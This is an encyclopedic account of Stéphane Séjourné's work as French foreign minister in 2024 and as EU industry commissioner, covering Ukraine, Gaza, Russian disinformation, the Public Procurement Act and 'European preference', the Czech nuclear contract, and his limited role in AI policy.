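Séjourné became Minister for Europe and Foreign Affairs on 11 January 2024. At 38, he was the youngest person to hold the post since the Fifth Republic began in 1958. The constitution makes the president head of the armed forces and chief treaty negotiator, and by custom presidents treat foreign policy as their own domain. The minister runs the diplomatic service, summons ambassadors, answers to parliament and represents France among the EU's foreign ministers, who must agree unanimously on sanctions. He has some freedom over wording, timing and which subjects to prioritise.

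The appointment surprised diplomats. Irish's *In sign of solidarity, new French foreign minister heads to Ukraine* called Séjourné a novice on the international scene, and the Kyiv Post contrasted him with his predecessor, Catherine Colonna, a professional diplomat. Séjourné replied at the handover that he knew "the power of diplomacy and negotiation". Two years of holding together a group from more than twenty countries gave him some grounds for saying so, though he had never handled a war or a hostage case. Irish also gave the better argument for him, that he was close to Macron, whereas Colonna had carried no real political weight. A foreign government could assume that he knew what the president thought.

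#### Ukraine

He arrived in Kyiv on 13 January, two days into the job. French diplomats told Irish that the ministry had planned the trip under Colonna and thought it important to keep. Volodymyr Zelensky thanked him for a signal "from France, from President Macron", according to the President of Ukraine's *Volodymyr Zelenskyy met with France's Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2024). According to The Local's *New French foreign minister in Kyiv for first trip abroad* (2024), Séjourné offered to help Ukraine make more of its own weapons, and his counterpart, Dmytro Kuleba, said the two countries would work on the legal and other conditions for their defence companies to cooperate.

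Macron took the major decisions. He signed a ten-year security agreement with Zelensky on 16 February, and ten days later he refused to rule out sending Western troops to Ukraine, which startled several allies. The next day Séjourné had to explain to the Assembly what this might mean. He spoke of mine clearance, cyber defence and weapons production, which he said would not make France a party to the war.

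#### Gaza and the genocide case

South Africa had accused Israel of genocide in Gaza in a case at the International Court of Justice. On 17 January Séjourné told deputies that "accusing the Jewish state of genocide crosses a moral threshold" and that nobody should exploit the notion for political ends, as Justice Info's *France says accusing Israel of genocide 'crosses moral threshold'* reported. In the same reply, which the Assemblée nationale published, he said Israel had to respect the law like everyone else and that its systematic strikes on Gaza must stop.

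Danièle Obono, the left-wing deputy who had asked the question, replied that committing genocide was what crossed a legal and moral threshold, according to The New Arab's *France MPs slam FM's opposition to Israel genocide case* (2024). Common Dreams' *French Foreign Minister Rebuked for Suggesting Israel Is Immune From Genocide Charges* reported the charge that France now thought genocide law did not apply to Israel. Séjourné had not gone that far, but he had condemned the accusation itself rather than questioning whether South Africa could prove it.

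His ministry moved to the narrower position nine days later, when the Court ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statements made by the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs Spokesperson* (2024) affirmed support for the Court and said France would submit observations on how to interpret the Genocide Convention, which would stress that genocide requires proof of intent. The spokesperson also repeated Séjourné's line that words must keep their meaning.

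By mid-February Séjourné was calling a ceasefire indispensable and an Israeli offensive in Rafah unjustifiable. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Situation à Gaza et à Rafah*, he told deputies that he had raised the strikes there with Benjamin Netanyahu in person and that France had imposed sanctions on 28 violent settlers that day. The Communist Jean-Paul Lecoq heckled him, saying that speeches did not stop bombs.

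Séjourné went further on 9 April, saying in an interview that pressure on Israel to let aid through could go "up to sanctions", according to Reuters' *French foreign minister suggests sanctions on Israel to get aid into Gaza*. The European Jewish Association reported that Manuel Valls, a former prime minister, called the remarks extremely serious and irresponsible. The next day Séjourné told the Assembly that there was no plan "at this stage" for general sanctions, as Al Arabiya's *No plan yet for sanctions on Israel to get aid into Gaza* (2024) recorded. It is not known whether the Élysée had reined him in or he had spoken loosely, but because he backed away from the threat within a day, it put little pressure on Israel.

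In May 2024, Séjourné said that recognising a Palestinian state was not taboo but that the conditions were not yet right. Macron recognised one in September 2025, a year after Séjourné left the ministry. Sabrina Sebaihi, a Green deputy who wanted immediate recognition, had called him the "ministre étranger aux affaires" (minister who is a stranger to affairs) instead of the "ministre des affaires étrangères" during a sitting of the Assemblée nationale.

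He took a more active part in Lebanon, where Israel and the armed movement Hezbollah were exchanging fire across the border. In February he brought the Lebanese government a written French plan under which Hezbollah's fighters would pull back about ten kilometres. Hezbollah refused to discuss it while the war in Gaza went on. The fighting became a full war that autumn, and the United States and France brokered a ceasefire in November, after he had left the ministry.

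#### Iran

Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel on the night of 13 April 2024. French forces in the region, under Macron's authority, helped shoot some of them down. Séjourné had the Iranian ambassador summoned and supported wider EU sanctions on Iran's drone and missile makers, which member states agreed in May. In June, France, Britain and Germany won a vote at the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency to censure Iran for failing to cooperate with nuclear inspectors.

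Iran was meanwhile holding several French citizens. It released one of them, Louis Arnaud, in June, and Macron publicly thanked Oman for its help. Cécile Kohler and Jacques Paris were still in prison when Séjourné left office.

#### Russian disinformation

Séjourné left his clearest mark in countering Russian disinformation. In early February his ministry summoned the Russian ambassador, and he promised to show the public evidence of the tools Russia used to spread disinformation, Polskie Radio reported. On 12 February he met the German and Polish foreign ministers near Paris and disclosed a network of at least 193 websites that spread pro-Russian material. The French called it Portal Kombat. The three ministers also set up a joint system for detecting and answering such campaigns, according to Reuters' *European powers warn of spike in Russian propaganda before EU elections* (2024).

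VIGINUM, an agency under the prime minister that monitors foreign interference online, had discovered the network. Three days later the French Foreign Ministry's *Statements made by the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs Spokesperson* (2024) reported VIGINUM's further finding that TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea, had played a major part in creating and running the sites. Séjourné's role was to publicise the network and bring in two allies. French officials conceded that the sites had so far made few inroads, but said they wanted to warn voters before the European election.

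The network continued to operate after it was exposed. VIGINUM found another 31 sites at the end of March, and the operation was by then targeting 19 EU countries, Polskie Radio reported. In April Séjourné called for EU-wide sanctions on anyone who spread or financed Russian disinformation, according to Table.Media's *Disinformation* (2024). The EU created a sanctions regime covering Russian information manipulation and other covert attacks that October.

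From 16 July 2024, Séjourné was a caretaker foreign minister who could handle only day-to-day business, so he had full powers for about six months. Jean-Noël Barrot replaced him on 21 September, five days after Macron proposed Séjourné for the European Commission.

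## European Commissioner for industry since December 2024

### Nomination and hearing

Macron had first proposed Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market since 2019, for a second term. Breton withdrew on 16 September 2024, accusing Commission president Ursula von der Leyen of pressing France to drop him "for personal reasons" and offering it a more influential portfolio in return. Macron nominated Séjourné within hours. The Élysée told reporters that Séjourné met all the criteria and that France wanted a key post covering industrial and technological sovereignty and competitiveness, according to De La Feld (2024), in *France names Stéphane Séjourné as candidate for EU commissioner*.

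De La Feld found it hard to imagine that Séjourné could know these subjects better than Breton, who had run industrial groups and helped to pass the EU's laws on digital services, digital markets and AI. Séjourné's advantage was political, since he had Macron's trust and had led one of the parliamentary groups whose votes von der Leyen needed, whereas Breton had quarrelled with her in public.

The exchange gave France a grander title but a smaller portfolio. Breton had run industry, the single market, digital policy, the defence industry and space. Von der Leyen gave Séjourné only industry and the single market. Digital policy went to Henna Virkkunen of Finland, whose title included "tech sovereignty", and defence and space went to Andrius Kubilius of Lithuania.

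MEPs questioned Séjourné on 12 November 2024. He promised to help industry recover while cutting its emissions, to close the investment gap with public and private money, to reduce reporting duties and to modernise the single market for services. He also promised to review the public procurement rules, which govern how public authorities buy goods, services and works. This account comes from his own political group, in an article by Cuena Vilches, *Stéphane Séjourné, entrusted with the job of regaining Europe's industrial competitive edge*, which contains no criticism of the hearing. The main groups delayed the verdict on him for a week while they fought over the Spanish and Italian candidates. Parliament approved the whole Commission on 27 November by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions.

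### What he runs and what he coordinates

The president of the Commission sets out each member's tasks in a mission letter. Séjourné's letter, dated 1 December 2024, gives him two jobs with very different powers.

He directly runs the portfolio for industry, small businesses and the single market. He has a department to draft laws and enforce existing ones, and his Commission profile lists more than a dozen tasks, including new laws on industrial decarbonisation and the circular economy, a competitiveness fund, a steel plan and the revision of procurement law. He also enforces the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, under which the Commission can act against companies that compete in the EU with unfair support from non-EU governments. He is responsible for intellectual property, which his 2020 report covered, but Virkkunen's department handles copyright, the report's main subject.

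His second job is to guide the Commission's work on research, productivity, trade, customs and financial markets. Other commissioners hold those portfolios and have their own departments. Séjourné can call them together and press for a common position, but he cannot give them orders, and the full Commission must approve every proposal, including his own. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French MEP from his group, compared the role to conducting an orchestra and to leading a parliamentary group.

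### The procurement reform

The Public Procurement Act, which he presented on 9 September 2026, is the proposal that best shows what he can do with the post. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2.6 trillion a year on procurement, or 15 per cent of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. EU rules cover only about €600 billion of that, according to EU Reporter's *Commission seeks views on the revision of the public procurement directives* (2025), partly because they exempt smaller contracts.

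The most disputed part is European preference, rules that favour European-made goods in public spending. France has wanted this for decades. Von der Leyen had promised it in her programme for 2024 to 2029 and again in her 2025 State of the Union address, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so Séjourné was carrying out a policy she had already adopted. The Commission consulted the public until 26 January 2026 and missed its own second-quarter deadline.

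The Act would replace three 2014 directives with a single regulation and cut the number of procurement procedures from five to three. It would also connect national tendering websites, so that a company could enter its details once and bid anywhere in the EU. Séjourné illustrated the point at his press conference with a tall pile of forms beside a short one. EUbusiness' *New Europe-focused EU public procurement rules could save EUR 650m* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the Act would save companies €570 million a year and public buyers €80 million. The total is about 0.1 per cent of the spending the rules cover, so the economic case depends far more on what authorities would buy than on reduced paperwork.

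#### A city buying buses

A city buying electric buses must open a large contract to bidders across the EU, though it may already favour European bidders to some extent. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled, in cases about a Turkish builder (*Kolin*) and a Chinese train maker (*Qingdao*), that companies from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU cannot claim equal treatment. But authorities tend to avoid criteria that favour European bidders because they fear legal challenges, as Romano (2026) explained in *The EU reforms public procurement rules; 'European preference' is introduced*.

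Under the proposal, the city would use an online tool run by the Commission to check whether each bidder and product was "covered", meaning that an international agreement gives them access to EU contracts. American and Japanese suppliers generally have such access, and Chinese ones do not. According to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, the city could then deal with a Chinese bid by limiting the tender to European and covered companies, requiring a minimum share of European or covered content, or giving European and covered bids an advantage in price or points. The city could exclude a bid if less than half its value came from Europe, according to the trade site magyarbusz.info's *New public procurement reform could provide a protective umbrella* (2026). Séjourné said the city could also turn away a European company that offered a Chinese product.

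If the city let the Chinese bid compete, quality would normally have to count for at least 30 per cent of the score, and the city could treat European origin as part of quality. Suppose a Chinese manufacturer asks €400,000 a bus and a European one €500,000, and the city gives 70 points for price, in proportion to the lowest bid, and 30 for quality. The Chinese bid gets all 70 points for price and the European bid gets 56, so the European manufacturer must score more than 14 points higher on quality to win. If the city gave 15 of the quality points for European origin, the European bid would win, provided the buses were otherwise equal.

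The city would also have to consider security risks, which matter for buses that send data to their manufacturer and receive remote diagnostics. It could still buy the Chinese buses, because the Act contains no blanket duty to buy European (Kroet and Pandiello, 2026, *EU's procurement overhaul sets framework for 'European preference'*). But the Commission could make the preference compulsory for particular purchases if the EU's strategic interests required it, for example if supplies were at risk.

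Harder cases would include the buses that BYD, the Chinese electric-vehicle company, assembles in Hungary. Whether a city could exclude them would depend on the rules of origin and on how much of their value, especially that of the battery, came from China.

#### BYD in Berlin

When he presented the Act, Séjourné said that if it passed unchanged, nobody could blame the European commissioner for BYD buses in Berlin. According to Euractiv's *On ne peut pas reprocher à Bruxelles la présence de bus chinois*, he complained that local authorities too often bought American or Chinese goods and then claimed that Brussels had stopped them from choosing European ones.

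He had a point about the excuse, but he overstated the change. The European Commission itself says the power to prefer European bids codifies existing case law. Cities would gain legal certainty and a convenient way to check origin, but they would still have to pay for more expensive buses.

The remark was also aimed at Germany, which has usually opposed restrictions on trade with China. German politicians are now divided on this. In 2025 the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, criticised the state railway, Deutsche Bahn, for ordering 200 electric buses from BYD, and called for "local patriotism".

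#### Objections and progress

Two weeks after the presentation, Germany called for the "Made with Europe" rules to be open to the EU's trade partners, while France wanted to reserve public contracts for European-made goods, according to Euronews' *Germany seeks wider 'Made with Europe' rules in clash with France* (2026). A wide definition of "European" protects trade agreements and keeps more bidders in each tender, while a narrow one directs more orders to European factories but raises prices and makes other countries more likely to shut out European exporters.

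BusinessEurope, the main employers' lobby, liked the simplification but warned that procurement could not solve every strategic problem, and wanted more cross-border competition. The European Trade Union Confederation welcomed the move away from choosing the lowest price, and asked for limits on subcontracting and a preference for companies that negotiate wages with unions. Luxembourg's economy minister, Lex Delles, welcomed the simpler rules when Séjourné visited in late September, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Visitt vun EU-Industriekommissär* (2026).

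Marko Turudić, a professor at the University of Zagreb, said in Euractiv's *Marchés publics* that some governments have begun to discriminate against goods from other EU countries as well. A Polish bus maker gains little from European preference if a French city prefers French buses. magyarbusz.info, a site that writes for the bus industry, doubted that protection would help for long if manufacturers did not also cut their costs and develop new models faster.

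The Act is still a proposal. National ministers debated it on 3 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). The rules would apply two years after entering into force, so even with a quick agreement, cities could not use them until the last year of Séjourné's term.

### Other legislation

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
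|---|---|---|
| Single market strategy | 21 May 2025 | Policy document without legal force |
| Industrial Accelerator Act | March 2026 | Proposal; ministers debated it on 3 December |
| Public Procurement Act | 9 September 2026 | Proposal; ministers debated it on 3 December |
| Omnibus packages | From February 2025 | Twelve proposed and six agreed by August 2026 |

In the single market strategy, Séjourné named ten main barriers to trade inside the EU, which the Commission called the "Terrible Ten". They include slow recognition of professional qualifications, differing packaging rules and restrictions by large suppliers on where retailers may buy their stock. Many of these barriers are national rules, or EU rules that governments apply differently, so he can remove them only if governments cooperate or the Commission takes those governments to court. In August 2026, von der Leyen still described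 the remaining barriers as equivalent to tariffs of up to 45 per cent on goods and 110 per cent on services.

The Industrial Accelerator Act goes further than the procurement reform because it would oblige buyers to act. It sets minimum requirements for European origin and low-carbon production for certain products that governments buy or subsidise, according to Mondaq's *The EU Industrial Accelerator Act takeaways for public procurement*. These products include aluminium, cement, vehicles and clean technologies. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference* (2026), von der Leyen told French employers that the Act carried Séjourné's "trademark".

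The Commission's text treats goods from many trade partners as European if the partner does not discriminate against EU producers. Euractiv reported that France wanted stricter rules and Germany defended the Commission's version. On this point, the French commissioner's proposal was therefore closer to Germany's position than to France's. Parliament's negotiators proposed excluding partners by default and admitting only those that met strict criteria. Governments were also divided in the spring, when some asked for European-origin requirements for steel, according to a note by the Austrian Ministry of Justice.

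An omnibus package is a proposal that amends several EU laws at once, in this case to reduce administrative work. According to von der Leyen, the Commission had proposed twelve by late August 2026 and expected them to save companies about €17 billion a year. She said Parliament and the Council had agreed six, which were expected to save €6 billion, so about two thirds of the expected savings still depended on the other six. The Commission aims to cut the administrative burden by 25 per cent by 2029, or 35 per cent for small and medium-sized companies. It has put the overall target at €37.5 billion a year, more than twice the expected savings from all twelve packages.

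Séjourné shares credit for the simplification work with Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, who leads it, and with other commissioners, who wrote several of the packages. Séjourné's main contribution was a proposal, made on the same day as his single market strategy, for lighter rules for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small business but employ fewer than 750 people. The programme has drawn criticism for its haste. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the way the Commission had prepared the first omnibus, which cut back companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their suppliers.

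### The Czech nuclear contract

Séjourné's power over foreign subsidies led to the sharpest dispute of his first year. In July 2024 the Czech government had chosen Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), a South Korean state company, to build two reactors at Dukovany for about €16 billion. The losing bidder, the French state-owned company EDF, complained to the Commission that KHNP could not have offered its price and guarantees without help from the South Korean government.

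In May 2025 Séjourné wrote to the Czech industry minister, Lukáš Vlček, asking him not to sign the contract while the Commission examined the complaint. He said there were significant indications of subsidies that could distort the EU market. A signed contract would be much harder to undo if the Commission later found against KHNP. KHNP denied receiving such subsidies. The Czech side argued that the tender had begun in 2022, before the regulation's procurement rules applied.

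Czech critics accused Séjourné of acting for EDF. The defence was that he had written as the commissioner responsible for the regulation and that his nationality had nothing to do with it. Foreign subsidies in procurement are in his portfolio. But he had been a minister in the French government, which owns EDF, when the company lost the tender, and his letter supported its request for a delay. Another commissioner could have signed the letter, which would have removed the most obvious objection.

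The letter was not binding. A Czech court had separately blocked the signing at EDF's request. A higher court lifted that order on 4 June 2025, and the Czech side and KHNP signed the contract the same day.

### Trade with China

In an interview with Euronews (2026) on 23 September, Séjourné called rebalancing trade with China "existential" for the EU. He said that the trade deficit was costing the EU thousands of jobs a week and that the EU would consider punitive trade measures if Beijing did not act. A month earlier, von der Leyen had said that imports from China had risen by 45 per cent in five years, that European exports to China were falling, and that the deficit had reached nearly €1 billion a day.

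Séjourné opposed the EU-China investment agreement in 2021 over forced labour, but as commissioner he argues mainly on the basis of jobs and industrial capacity. He cannot impose tariffs himself, because Maroš Šefčovič is responsible for trade and leads the EU's response to China. Séjourné's office contributes ideas to that response, according to La Lettre's *Commission vice-president's team helps shape EU trade response to China* (2026). He controls foreign-subsidy cases in procurement and the two proposals on European preference, which are not yet law.

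### Artificial intelligence

Séjourné has played only a small part in AI policy since joining the Commission. Virkkunen holds the technology portfolio, and her department includes the AI Office. The office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and sent developers the August 2026 copyright requests.

Séjourné has said little publicly about AI. He has argued for simpler rules in general but does not appear to have set out a separate position on the AI Act. Virkkunen led the work on the Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which was part of an omnibus on digital law. Séjourné has also made no substantial public statement on how European industry should use AI or on the risks of the most advanced models.

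His closest link to European computing capacity is through procurement. The Cloud and AI Development Act, another proposal still before Parliament and the Council, includes requirements to buy European, and his procurement reform would provide the common framework for such preferences. The effect may be modest. Euractiv reported that the cloud plan was expected to secure EU companies a market share of 1 to 10 per cent.

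On 16 September 2026, von der Leyen called for limits on how fast companies develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other countries, according to Euronews' *Discours sur l'état de l'Union* (2026). Séjourné is not known to have taken a public position on her call. His silence is weak evidence of his views, because commissioners rarely comment on a colleague's field and are expected to support the Commission's line.

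He also has no documented role in the industrial AI blueprint that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented to von der Leyen on 30 November 2026. Snabe warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe n'a que 12 à 18 mois pour rattraper les US* (2026). He proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030 and named advanced manufacturing and robotics among six priority sectors, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The Commission is reviewing the recommendations. If it accepts them, Séjourné may have to carry out some of them, because both sectors fall within his industrial portfolio.
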